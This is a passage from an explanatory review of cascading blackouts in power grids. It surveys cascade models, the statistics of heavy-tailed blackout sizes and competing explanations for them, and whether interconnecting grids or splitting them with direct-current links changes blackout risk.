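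Growing demand brings the grid closer to its limits, and each blackout prompts upgrades that restore spare capacity. In the simulations Dobson and colleagues describe in their 2007 overview, the average line settled at about 70% of its capacity and blackout sizes followed a power law, as they do at a critical point. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the system reaches its critical point without anyone tuning it. If real grids behave this way, spare capacity won't keep them safe for long, because rising demand will use it up.

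The OPA researchers also simulated operators who had become better at handling small problems, by stopping overloaded lines from tripping whenever there were fewer than ten of them. Small cascades became rarer, but without small blackouts to prompt upgrades, the simulated grid settled into a different state, with more large cascades in the long run. Something similar happens in a forest when crews put out every small fire and brush builds up. The researchers left open how close real grids are to such an equilibrium, and Janicka and colleagues judge the statistical evidence for self-organisation insufficient. They prove that a power law can also arise from uneven demand. In their model, a few cities are far larger than the rest, and the size of a blackout depends mainly on whether it cuts off one of them.

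On a 1,553-node model of the Western Interconnection, OPA matched the recorded distribution of blackout sizes and the number of generations, but not the rate at which failures spread in the later stages of a cascade. It also produced too few failures near the previous failure, probably because it leaves out faulty protective equipment and parallel lines.

### Where the next failure happens

On a power grid, the first line to overload after another trips may be far away, whereas in many network models failures pass from neighbour to neighbour. Dobson and colleagues traced each outage in their 14 years of records on a map of the network. In 23% of steps from one failure to the next, the same line failed again. In 17% the next failure was on an adjoining line, and in 60% it was somewhere else. Half the steps covered more than 160 kilometres of line, and an eighth covered more than 640.

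Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) note in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* that failures repeatedly jumped hundreds of kilometres in the western United States blackout of July 2, 1996. They replace the map of the grid with an influence graph, which connects two lines if one's failure tends to precede the other's in simulations, however far apart the lines are. Each line has its own λ. In an example with nine lines, one had a λ of 3.78 and all the others were below 1.

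They then built an influence graph for a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,896 lines and transformers. They simulated the loss of each of the nearly 4.2 million possible pairs, and only 3,170 pairs led to further failures. Most components had a λ of zero, while a few set off many others. Cascades generated from the graph had almost the same distribution of sizes as those in the simulation it came from, although this tests the graph only against another model, not a real grid.

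Because failures can jump to distant parts of a grid, a method based only on the network's shape can misidentify where the grid is vulnerable. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested this on 40 areas of the Eastern Interconnection. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared two measures of network damage with the size of the blackout in a power-flow simulation. One measure, connectivity loss, is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.48 across all simulations and 0.21 for random failures. Some disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

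The choice of model also affects advice on what to protect. In a 2009 paper based on network shape, Wang and Rong had argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. Their paper drew attention from the US government and the press. In the power-flow simulations, removing the ten busiest nodes in an area cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and only 5% for the ten least busy. The two papers used different measures of load, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is wide.

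This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Kornbluth and colleagues that the laws of flow matter little, because the two groups asked different questions. A simplified network may be good enough to estimate how cascade sizes vary but still fail to identify the substations that most need protection.

### The few lines that overload

*Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) is the largest study of this kind and covers the United States and southern Canada. It uses 46 snapshots of the three interconnections there, from 2008 to 2013, in different seasons and at high and low demand. The grid has about 100,000 lines. In each simulation, the researchers removed three random lines, then calculated how the power redistributed and how fast the overloaded lines heated up. They removed the first line to overheat, recalculated,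 and continued until no more lines overheated. If the grid split, they rebalanced supply and demand in each part.

Lines that went dead only because others had failed were nearly four times as common as lines that overheated. Only 10.8% of the links between substations failed from overload in at least one snapshot, and about 2% of all links accounted for 85% of the overload failures. The vulnerable set at any one time was smaller still, averaging 48 of 7,637 lines in Texas. Its members changed with the season and demand, though many recurred.

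Serious disturbances differed from harmless ones mostly in their location. Cascades that cut off 300 MW or more tended to start closer to the vulnerable set than smaller ones did, and their three initial failures tended to be closer together. This qualifies the premise that nothing at the site of the first fault limits the damage. An engineer who knew that day's vulnerable set could tell which faults were more dangerous.

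The study also found that failures in the Eastern Interconnection generally stayed near the region where the researchers had removed the first three lines, although they often skipped over neighbouring lines. The 2003 cascade went much further, but it spread mostly through power swings and mistaken relay trips, which the simulation leaves out. The finding that failures tend to stay regional therefore applies only to cascades caused by overloads alone, not to blackouts in general.

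Vulnerable lines also tend to fail in groups. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017), a companion study of the Texas grid, simulated 5,000 cascades for each of 24 snapshots of the grid. The variance in cascade size was larger in every snapshot than it would be if each line failed independently at its own rate, by anything from 18% to nearly 40 times. A statistical model that included the groups matched the simulated sizes in 21 of the 24 snapshots. The three exceptions all came at times of high demand, when accurate predictions would be most useful.

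### What the models leave out

| Model | How failure spreads | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Branching process | Each failure causes a random number of others | The network, the load and any difference between components |
| CASCADE | Each failure adds the same load to every component | Location, timing and operators |
| Motter-Lai | Traffic moves to other short paths | The laws of power flow and load shedding |
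| OPA | Overloaded lines trip with a set probability | Voltage, frequency, timing and faulty relays |
| Yang and colleagues' simulation | Overloaded lines overheat | Voltage, power swings and relay behaviour |

OPA and the simulations by Yang and colleagues both use an approximation called DC power flow, although the grid it describes runs on alternating current. The approximation takes the formula used for India's long lines, P = (V²/X) × sin δ, holds the voltage constant everywhere and replaces sin δ with δ. The flow on each line is then proportional to δ/X. Computers can solve these linear equations fast enough for researchers to run millions of cascades.

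DC power-flow models hold voltage constant. In 2003, however, low voltage helped to trip healthy lines, and in 2025 the cascade spread through rising voltage. In a DC model of Spain on 28 April 2025, lightly loaded lines would have made the grid look safe. A University of Manchester model does represent voltage collapse, along with automatic load shedding. When applied to a 1,000-node representation of a European grid, it also showed a critical loading at which the average blackout size suddenly increased. But models that include voltage take more computing and need more data about each piece of equipment.

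Recent work has not closed this gap. Nazari and Varmazyari (2026), in *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems*, cite the blackout in Spain and Portugal as a reason for better models. In their model, the more overloaded a line is, the more likely it is to trip next. They use it to calculate the expected loss of demand for each starting failure, and they tested it on a standard 39-node network. The model uses DC power flow, and they leave voltage collapse to future research.

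In *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, Zhou, Li and Lu (2026) address a different limitation, that a model fitted to one grid is usually no use on another. They trained a neural network on simulated cascades from a few grids, then used it to rank the lines of grids outside the training set. It identified more of the vulnerable lines than two standard measures of line importance did. Such a tool could save grid operators from fitting a new model every time they add or retire a line. But its training cascades also come from DC power flow, so it can learn which lines are likely to overload but not which generators will disconnect when the voltage rises.

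## How often large blackouts happen, and why the tail is heavy

On average, the Western Interconnection has a blackout of more than 1,000 MW every ten months and one of more than 10,000 MW every 11 years. Carreras and colleagues derive these figures from reports that utilities filed between 1984 and 2006. A blackout ten times larger is only about 13 times rarer. If sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the loss of 30,390 MW in the West on August 10, 1996 would have been practically impossible. A branching process produces such a heavy tail only when λ is close to 1, but other mechanisms can produce one.

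### The records and their flaws

US rules required utilities to report any uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more that lasted over 15 minutes, any emergency load shedding of 100 MW or more, and any event that cut off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. NERC published the reports. Most local outages are too small to appear in them.

The blackout data contain duplicates, gaps and errors. Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found six entries for the 2003 blackout and none for March to November 1998. Many entries gave either the megawatts lost or the customers affected but not both, so they estimated the missing figure by assuming 300 customers per megawatt. The database listed the load lost in the August 10, 1996 blackout as 0 MW. Carreras and colleagues used 30,390 MW, from an expert account, while Hines and colleagues list 12,500 MW.

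Of the 15 largest blackouts on Hines and colleagues' list, hurricanes caused seven, ice and winter storms caused three, and only five involved cascading failure. A hurricane that knocks down thousands of local lines is a common-cause failure, so a heavy tail in this record does not prove that cascades cause it. Storms don't seem to explain the whole tail either. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about half of them related to weather. The sizes of the other half followed the same distribution as the full set.

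### Measuring the tail

For sizes above some threshold m, a power law means that

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

Small blackouts do not follow it, so researchers have to decide where the tail begins. Carreras and colleagues used a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had devised. For each candidate m, they took the n blackouts at least that large and calculated

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

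They then measured the widest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and chose the m that minimized it. Finally, they calculated p, the chance that data from a true power law would stray at least that far from the curve. They treated a p above about 0.1 as a good fit.

| Analysis | Grid and measure | Tail starts at | α | How much rarer a blackout ten times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | Western, load shed | 260 MW | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 10 times |
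| Carreras and colleagues | Eastern, load shed | 245 MW | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 7 times |
| Carreras and colleagues | North America, load shed | 850 MW | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 14 times |
| Hines and colleagues | North America, load shed | 1,012 MW | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 16 times |
| Carreras and colleagues | North America, customers | 90,000 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 7 times |
| Hines and colleagues | North America, customers | 291,000 | 1.14 | 14 times |
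| Clauset, Shalizi and Newman | North America, customers | 230,000 | 1.3 | 20 times |

The Eastern fit for load shed is poor (p = 0.04), which Carreras and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large blackouts. The exponent for the whole continent is also higher than those for the Western and Eastern grids, even though they supply most of its data, probably because of the threshold where the tail starts. Hines and colleagues got an α of 0.90 when they started the tail at 300 MW, 0.97 at 500 MW and 1.19 at 1,016 MW. A true power law would give the same α at every threshold, so the curve seems to steepen as blackouts get larger.

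Hines and colleagues also tried a Weibull distribution, whose tail eventually falls much faster than a power law's. It badly underestimated the largest blackouts. But above 1,016 MW its p-value was 0.19, against 0.76 for the power law, so by this test the power law fits better there, but the Weibull isn't ruled out. An α of roughly 1 is a fair summary of the North American data, though the second digit is unreliable.

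The value 1 matters because a power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less. A real grid limits how large a blackout can be, so the mean is finite, but it is very hard to measure. Carreras and colleagues estimated that Western blackouts above 100 MW average about 1,500 MW. They then generated artificial years from the historical data, and the average for a single year came within 500 MW of that figure only 15% of the time. Ten-year averages came that close only about half the time.

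### Newer data

Biswas and Goehring (2018), in *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics*, fitted 1,193 US outages from 2002 to 2016 and got an α of 1.30 for customers affected. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, got 1.31 from the federal reports for 2002 to 2018. The two periods overlap almost entirely, so the second estimate adds little independent evidence.

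The most recent analyses cover local distribution networks. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured the customer minutes lost in each event at five US utilities and found exponents from 0.71 to 1.44. They calculate that at four of the five, a usable estimate of the average size of large events could require over a hundred times as many events as an estimate based on logarithms, which could mean centuries of data.

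Blackout sizes in other countries also appear to have heavy tails. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier results that convert to an α of about 0.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China. Some of these studies measured blackout size in energy and others in power, so the differences between countries may not mean much.

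### Where the curve has to end

Carreras and colleagues estimate that the largest possible blackout in the West, the loss of the whole interconnection, would be about 150,000 MW, five times the largest loss in the record. The North American data don't show the shape of the distribution near that size.

Cascade models also leave the shape of the tail uncertain. In these models, whole-grid blackouts are exponentially rare if λ stays below 1, but can be more common than the power law would suggest if λ is above 1.

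The West has never had a total blackout, but this tells us little about the risk of one. The record has 102 Western blackouts of 260 MW or more in 22 years, or 4.6 a year. If α is 1 and the power law holds up to the size of the entire interconnection, one in 577 of these would black out all of it, which is about one every 125 years. The chance of seeing none in 22 years would then be 84%.

Extrapolating in the other direction is just as shaky. Hines and colleagues calculated the size of blackout that North America should expect to reach or exceed with a 1% chance in any year. There were 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 MW, so the size S roughly satisfies

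5.3 × (1,000/S)^α = 0.01

With an α of 1.2, S is 186,000 MW, three times the loss in the 2003 blackout. Lowering α to 1.15 raises S to 233,000 MW, and lowering it to 1 would raise S to about 530,000 MW. All three values exceed the Western Interconnection's entire demand, so only the Eastern Interconnection could have a blackout that large, although the fit pools data from both. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) concedes that such extrapolation is very uncertain but argues that ignoring the largest possible events would be worse.

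### What a higher ceiling does to the expected cost

Suppose that α is 1 and m is 260 MW, close to the Western values, and that the power law holds up to a ceiling L. A cascade that would have grown past L stops there because it has blacked out everything. The mean size is the area under the curve of P(X > x). That is m for the stretch below the threshold, plus the area under m/x between m and L:

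mean = m(1 + ln(L/m))

Raising the ceiling L on blackout size tenfold, from 15,000 MW to 150,000 MW, raises the mean blackout by only 46%, from 1,314 MW to 1,913 MW.

Costs may grow faster than size, since a larger blackout can take longer to repair and leaves fewer neighbours able to help. If cost goes with the square of size, the expected cost is proportional to

2mL − m²

which rises almost exactly in step with L.

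| Cost of a blackout grows as | Expected cost when L rises from 15 to 150 GW | Share of expected cost from whole-grid blackouts when L is 150 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.46 times as high | 14% |
| Size to the power 1.5 | 3.4 times as high | 34% |
| Size squared | 10.1 times as high | 50% |

In the last row, half of the expected cost comes from an event that makes up 0.17% of blackouts and has never happened in the West.

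The square is an illustration, and it makes cost rise faster with size than the published estimates do. Carreras and colleagues use a power of 1.5, because the duration of large blackouts in their data grows at least as fast as the square root of the load lost. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration, which would make cost proportional to size. Both groups had poor data on duration. When Carreras and colleagues added one hypothetical blackout of 150,000 MW to the Western record, the estimated risk from blackouts above 1,000 MW doubled if cost was proportional to size, and rose almost fivefold with the power of 1.5.

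The example assumes that the power law holds all the way up to the ceiling L, whatever L is. If something else stops Western cascades at, say, 40,000 MW, raising L from 50,000 to 150,000 MW has no effect. The example also keeps α and the number of blackouts fixed as L rises, but a real grid that grew tenfold is unlikely to keep both fixed.

### Does the grid drive itself to the edge?

One explanation for the heavy tail is self-organised criticality, which keeps the simulated grid in the OPA model near its critical point. In 2004, Carreras and colleagues tested whether real grids behave the same way by comparing blackouts with avalanches in a computer model of a sandpile, which organises itself to a critical state. In the sandpile model, grains fall at random, and wherever the slope gets too steep, sand topples and may set off more toppling further down.

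The researchers adjusted the rate of grains falling on the sandpile until avalanches were as frequent as blackouts. After rescaling, avalanche and blackout sizes followed nearly the same curve. They also compared the Hurst exponent, which measures long-term memory in a series. A value of 0.5 means no memory, and a higher value means that periods with many or large blackouts tend to persist. The exponent for the blackout series was about 0.6, and the series' curve closely matched the sandpile's.

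Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, used four more years of the same data to dispute the explanation based on self-organised criticality. They argued that waiting times between events in a self-organised critical system should follow an exponential distribution, but the record had too many long gaps. They also found that about 30% of blackouts fell in July and August, whereas the 2004 study had detected no seasonal pattern. They still found a power-law tail for blackout size, with an α of 1.

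In their 2016 paper, Carreras and colleagues replied that the long gaps appear because the rate of blackouts changed slowly over the years. If blackouts happened at random, at a rate that varied evenly between 0.029 and 0.18 a day (the values they fitted for North America), about 1.9% of gaps would last more than 60 days, compared with 0.2% if the rate stayed at the midpoint. They added that waiting times reflect what triggers blackouts and have no bearing on whether the grid organises itself.

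The reply deals with the long gaps, but it also removes some of the theory's support. The 2004 study had cited exponential waiting times as evidence that the memory came from the grid and not from its triggers, but if waiting times have no bearing on the theory, they can't support it. The remaining evidence is the memory itself, which the longer record shows clearly only in the East, where the Hurst exponent is about 0.6. In the West it is 0.46 for load shed and 0.53 for customers, which is hard to distinguish from no memory, yet the Western tail is also heavy. Self-organisation may well happen, since utilities do strengthen their grids after blackouts, but these data give little reason to think it causes the heavy tail.

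Another theory, highly optimised tolerance, holds that engineers concentrate their limited resources on the failures they expect, which leaves the grid vulnerable to rare large ones. Stubna and Fowler fitted it to the North American data in 2003. Their version gives an α of exactly 1, but only if failures spread in one dimension. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers generally put the dimension of high-voltage networks above 2. They looked for signs of both theories in records of individual equipment failures, excluding blackouts, and found some support for each. They consider the origin of the power laws unsettled.

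### Do blackouts inherit the sizes of cities?

Nesti and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. City sizes follow a power law, and a blackout that cuts off a city is roughly as large as the city.

In the model, each node of the grid is a city, and each inhabitant uses one unit of power. The model spreads generation as evenly among the nodes as the line limits allow. A random line then fails, and overloaded lines trip one at a time until no remaining line is overloaded. If the grid splits, each island cuts either generation or demand until the two balance.

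Take a grid of six nodes, with one city of 9 million people and five places so small that we can ignore their demand. The grid normally runs its lines at up to 90% of their emergency limits. The city then generates enough for 2.25 million of its people, and each of the other nodes generates enough for 1.35 million. If a cascade separates two of the small nodes, the city loses power for 2.7 million people. In general, the loss is

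S = λ* · (k/n) · y

where λ* is the loading factor (0.9 here), k is the number of nodes cut off from the city, n is the total number of nodes and y is the city's population. If the city were ten times larger, the same cascade would cut off ten times as many people. The blackout sizes therefore have the same α as the city sizes, and the details of the grid affect only how likely it is that a blackout exceeds any given size.

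The proof relies on the fact that when a sum of independent heavy-tailed, power-law quantities is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. A very large blackout in the model therefore nearly always involves one giant city. The original proof also required that no two lines tie for most overloaded at any step. Janicka and colleagues built a network where two lines do tie, then extended the result to all connected networks by adding a rule for breaking ties.

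### How well the evidence supports the city account

The main evidence from real blackouts is that the exponents for city sizes and blackout sizes match. Nesti and colleagues found an α of 1.37 for US cities in the 2000 census and 1.31 for blackouts, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. But the blackout exponent depends heavily on the data and the threshold. Nesti and colleagues cite Carreras and colleagues in support of a finite mean, although five of the six exponents fitted in that paper are below 1. Those exponents would match the city exponent much less closely.

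Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German transmission grid, using real district populations and hourly snapshots covering a year. The blackout sizes did not follow a power law. They explain that the grid has fewer than 600 nodes and its cities do not change, so only the first line failure is random. A network would need roughly 10,000 nodes for the tail to emerge. In artificial grids that were large enough, blackout sizes followed a power law when city sizes did, but not when city sizes were more even.

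This defence is reasonable, and the North American grids are large enough for the theory to apply. But the paper's most realistic simulation did not produce the effect it was meant to explain. It did support one part of the mechanism. Nearly 98% of the simulated blackouts involved a single separation of the network at a loading factor of 0.7, and 90% did at 0.9. In a branching process, large blackouts would instead build up from many small steps.

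The effect of the time of day is harder to explain with the model of Nesti and colleagues. Biswas and Goehring found an α of 1.15 for outages that began during the day and 1.78 for those that began at night, when demand was lower. An outage ten times larger was therefore about 14 times rarer by day and 60 times rarer at night. City sizes are just as uneven at night, so α should stay the same in the model of Nesti and colleagues. Storms might explain part of the difference, because Hines and colleagues found that weather-related blackouts are more common in the afternoon. But Biswas and Goehring produced a similar change in α just by raising the load in a simple model that had no giant cities.

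Heavy tails also appear in measures that do not count people. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) finds that the chance of losing exactly k lines in a cascade falls roughly as k to the power −2.56. One of the five utilities that Ahmad and Dobson studied serves only about 11,600 customers in Muscatine, Iowa, and the α for its customer minutes is 0.74. This heavy tail can't come from a big city, but it may come from long repairs after storms, which suggests that heavy tails have more than one cause.

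Finally, the model's largest blackouts each centre on one large city, but the largest in the North American record, the 2003 cascade, blacked out several, including New York, Toronto, Detroit and Cleveland. City sizes probably affect the tail, since any count of customers depends on where people live, but the evidence that they determine its slope is weak.

### The people behind the cut

If Nesti and colleagues are even partly right, planners can estimate the maximum damage from a blackout in advance. Once a grid has split, a blackout caused by a shortage on one side can't affect more people than live on that side. Planners could therefore list the places where a grid is likely to split and count the people on each side.

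The people left short of power are a kind of inventory, but unlike explosives, they need not be where the accident starts. They may be hundreds of kilometres from the first fault, and their number depends on where the grid breaks. In India the same line tripped first on both days, but the second break left many more people short of power, so inspecting that line could not have shown which of the two blackouts to expect.

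The city explanation changes what is worth doing about large blackouts. In the model, lowering the loading factor from 0.9 to 0.7 makes a blackout of a given large size only about 30% less likely, if the grid still breaks in the same places. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubt that strengthening the grid is the best defence, and suggest investing in local generation and storage to help people get through a blackout, as Kolkata's island did in 2012.

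## Whether joining grids together makes the worst failures larger

The third premise of the argument was that larger interconnections carry a risk of larger failures. Joining two grids makes a larger blackout possible, but it also changes how often cascades start and how far they spread. Nobody can test this experimentally on real grids, so most of the evidence comes from models.

### What utilities gain by joining

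Joined grids share the spare capacity that covers a failed power plant, and they also even out changes in demand. Suppose sixteen towns each use 100 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. To cover two standard deviations, each town on its own needs 20 MW of spare capacity, or 320 MW in total. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the towns' combined demand is only 10 × √16 = 40 MW, so the joined towns need 80 MW. The real saving is smaller because a heatwave raises demand everywhere at once. Even *An algorithm for DC segmentation of AC power systems* (2023), which presents a method for splitting large grids, lists pooled inertia, steadier frequency and better reliability as benefits of joining them.

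Neighbours also help after a blackout, as France and Morocco did for Spain. But this help doesn't require a shared frequency, since direct-current links can deliver it too.

History gives the engineers' case some support. Cuba, Pakistan and Bangladesh have all had blackouts of their entire national grids, while neither the Eastern nor the Western Interconnection has ever failed completely. The comparison is rough, since those countries also have less money for maintenance and spare power plants.

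### One grid of 1,600 nodes or sixteen of 100

*Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) compares one connected grid with several separate grids of the same total size. It uses the OPA model, which combines cascades with years of growth and upgrades, on artificial networks of 100 to 1,600 nodes. Each node has about three lines, and demand is proportional to the number of nodes. The largest comparison is between one grid of 1,600 nodes and sixteen unconnected grids of 100 nodes each.

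The large grid had fewer blackouts because it had more power plants to draw on when local demand jumped and more routes for the power. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both arrangements. But the chance of a large loss fell off exponentially in the small grids, while the 1,600-node grid had a power-law tail, with fewer medium-sized blackouts than the small grids and a few enormous ones.

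To weigh one against the other, the researchers estimated the cost of each blackout by multiplying the power lost by the duration. They had no direct data on duration, so they assumed it grows in proportion to the power lost, which makes cost grow with the square of the power lost. On this assumption, one blackout of 1,600 MW costs sixteen times as much as sixteen blackouts of 100 MW combined.

They then divided the risk in the connected grid by the risk in separate 100-node grids, and called the size with the lowest ratio the best size:

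| Chance that an overloaded line fails | Best size (nodes) | Size above which one grid is worse than separate 100-node grids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 230 | about 500 |
| 0.037 | 332 | about 1,000 |
| 0.028 | 449 | not reported |
| 0.018 | 656 | above 1,600 |
| 0.009 | 1,895 | above 1,600 |

The best grid size increases as lines become more reliable. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest simulated network had 1,600 nodes.

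All of these best sizes depend on the assumption that cost rises with the square of the power lost. If cost is instead proportional to the power lost, the expected cost is the number of blackouts times their average size. The connected grid had fewer blackouts of about the same average size, so its expected cost is lower at every size tested, and the model gives no reason to limit the grid's size. Carreras and colleagues acknowledge that these two results alone would favour the bigger grid, but they consider that reading superficial because it ignores the tail. In later work they used a power of 1.5 instead of 2, which would presumably make the best size larger.

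The result is also hard to apply to a real grid. In AIP Publishing's *Is the Power Grid too Big?* (2014), Newman gives the best size as 500 to 700 nodes. The Western grid, with more than 16,000 nodes, would be over twenty times too large, but only two or three times too large in the 1,553-node version that the OPA researchers have also used. The best size can't be converted into megawatts either, because the demand at a node varies. OPA also leaves out frequency, so it doesn't capture the extra inertia of a large grid or the danger that its generators fall out of step.

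### A few links help, and more can hurt

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, varied the number of links between two networks instead of the size of one. They used a sandpile model in which grains of load land on random nodes. A node topples when it has as many grains as links, and sends one grain along each link. About one moving grain in a hundred disappears, so the networks don't fill up. Each network had 2,000 nodes, and each node had three links within its own network and a probability p of one link to the other.

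Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075, or a link for one node in thirteen, reduced the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network by 70%. The propagation rate λ helps to explain this. When a node topples, the average number of nodes it topples next is

- 1 − p/4 in its own network
- p/4 in the other network

When p is 0.075, these values are 0.981 and 0.019. They still add up to 1, so the links do not weaken the cascade as a whole. The links divert a little of it to the neighboring grid, where it usually dies out because most cascades are small.

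Beyond that number of links, the risk to each network rises again. Load that has crossed to the neighbour comes back more often, and the neighbour's own cascades spread in more easily. Each new link also lets the two nodes it joins hold more load, which can feed a cascade.

The largest cascades across both networks together grew as p rose, even where each network on its own was getting safer. This supports premise 3 only weakly, because the effect was small and came mostly from the extra load that the new links brought, not from the connection itself. The effect was about as large as that added load, and the largest cascades did not grow significantly when the researchers converted internal links into external ones instead of adding new ones. The warning still matters in practice, because utilities often build new lines to carry more power.

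Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. The largest cascades in the 504-node grid were smaller with eight links than with none, and smaller still with sixteen. The owners of two grids may disagree on how many links to build between them. When one artificial network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first was safest at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3.

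The two studies differ on which failures interconnection prevents. In OPA, joining grids made blackouts less frequent but gave them a heavier tail. In the sandpile, small cascades became more common as p rose, while each network's largest cascades at first became rarer. One likely reason is that a sandpile has no power plants. A neighbour can absorb load but can't do the main thing real neighbours do, which is send power to a region that is short of it. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't follow the laws of current or represent the flow of power from plants to customers.

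### Networks that cannot work without each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) reports a much bleaker result for two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. Its model links the nodes within each network at random and makes each node depend on one partner in the other network. If either partner fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network. Removing some nodes therefore cuts off others, whose partners in the second network then fail and cut off more nodes there, and failures continue to pass back and forth between the networks.

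Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

and for two dependent networks,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square appears because a node has to stay connected in both networks, and this requirement changes how the system fails. With four links per node on average, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a large connected group until 75% of its nodes are gone. The dependent pair fails at 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. Without any initial damage, a single network needs an average of more than one link per node to hold together, while the pair needs about 2.46.

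Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random damage well, but they are more fragile than other networks when coupled, because a hub can fail when its poorly connected partner in the other network does.

This differs from two grids joined by a power line, since neither grid normally needs the other to function. As a model of a grid and its control system, it also leaves out the control system's role in responding to overloads. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) included that role in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They simulated power flows in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and coupled a varying share of its nodes to a communication network, which let a control centre detect overloads and respond by cutting generation or demand. They then removed 5% of the nodes at random.

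The result depended on what a communication failure did to the power equipment:

| Version | Link between power and communications | Effect of coupling more nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues' rule | Either failure causes the other | Less robust |
| Ideal smart grid | Communications keep running on batteries | More robust |
| Non-ideal smart grid | A loss of power may disable communications, and the control centre then loses contact with those nodes | More robust |
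| Vulnerable smart grid | Plants and customers disconnect at once when their communication node fails | Less robust |

Korkali and colleagues consider the last version unrealistic, because engineers design real systems to avoid that dependence. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 resembles the third version, because it tripped no lines itself. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), accepts the distinction, stating that coupling makes the grid more robust unless a communication failure disables the power node. It also calls the lack of real data on coupled networks a significant problem, so it remains unclear how often real equipment behaves like the fourth version.

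### Replacing the borders with direct current

If a shared frequency lets a cascade cross a border, engineers could remove the shared frequency and keep the trade by replacing the alternating-current lines at the border with direct-current links, an approach called DC segmentation. The power systems expert George Loehr has argued since 1999 for breaking up the two largest North American grids in this way. ABB, which published the proposal, makes direct-current equipment. Loehr is right that people as far away as Oklahoma and Florida feel a major disturbance in Ontario, but they do not necessarily lose power, and Florida kept its supply during the 2003 blackout.

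China carried out the first such project in 2016, three years after India had done the opposite with its southern grid. Zhou, Rao and colleagues (2018) explain in *Principle and Application of Asynchronous Operation of China Southern Power Grid* that China did this because failures of direct-current lines were making the combined grid unstable. When a direct-current line trips inside a synchronous grid, its power shifts to parallel alternating-current lines and may overload them. If the line connects two separate grids, there are no parallel alternating-current lines for the power to shift to.

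In *Reducing blackout risk by segmenting European power grid with HVDC lines* (2025), Gomila, Carreras and colleagues simulated two possible borders of HVDC links, one along the Pyrenees and one dividing the continent into eastern and western halves. During a simulated blackout, a controller adjusted the flow on the links to minimize the loss of supply. Either border reduced the total blackout risk by about 30%. They judge the Pyrenees border the better investment because it needs far fewer new links for a similar benefit.

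The 2025 blackout does not fit this proposal well. France was almost unharmed with the existing lines, so a direct-current border could have added very little protection there. The border by itself would not have held down the voltage in Spain either. The simulations could not show this second limitation because they used OPA, a model that does not represent voltage.

*The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (Benedek and Ódor, 2025) models the European grid as 13,478 rotating machines, with the power flowing between neighbours depending on the sine of the angle between them. It compares a hypothetical grid in which Scandinavia shares the continent's frequency with versions in which 36 Baltic Sea cables carry direct current. Links set to constant power reduced the average cascade size at every level of transmitted power. Most of the links that adjusted to differences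 in frequency reduced it only up to a certain level of transmitted power. Frequencies varied more across the grid in all the direct-current versions, because the two sides no longer synchronized each other. The model assigns supply and demand to the nodes at random, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

### Planning the break in advance

Planned separation, or controlled islanding, keeps the grid connected in normal times and splits it only when a cascade threatens. *Controlled islanding for a hybrid AC/DC grid with VSC-HVDC* (2018) describes the task as quickly finding the least disruptive split that keeps every island within its operating limits. Just 30 areas can be sorted into two groups in about 537 million ways. Geography rules out most of them, but the best choice among the rest depends on how power is flowing at the time. In India, the north separated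 less than four seconds after the first line tripped. Automatic schemes would not have triggered in time in 2003, and the successful split in 2006 was accidental.

### A European grid without fossil fuels

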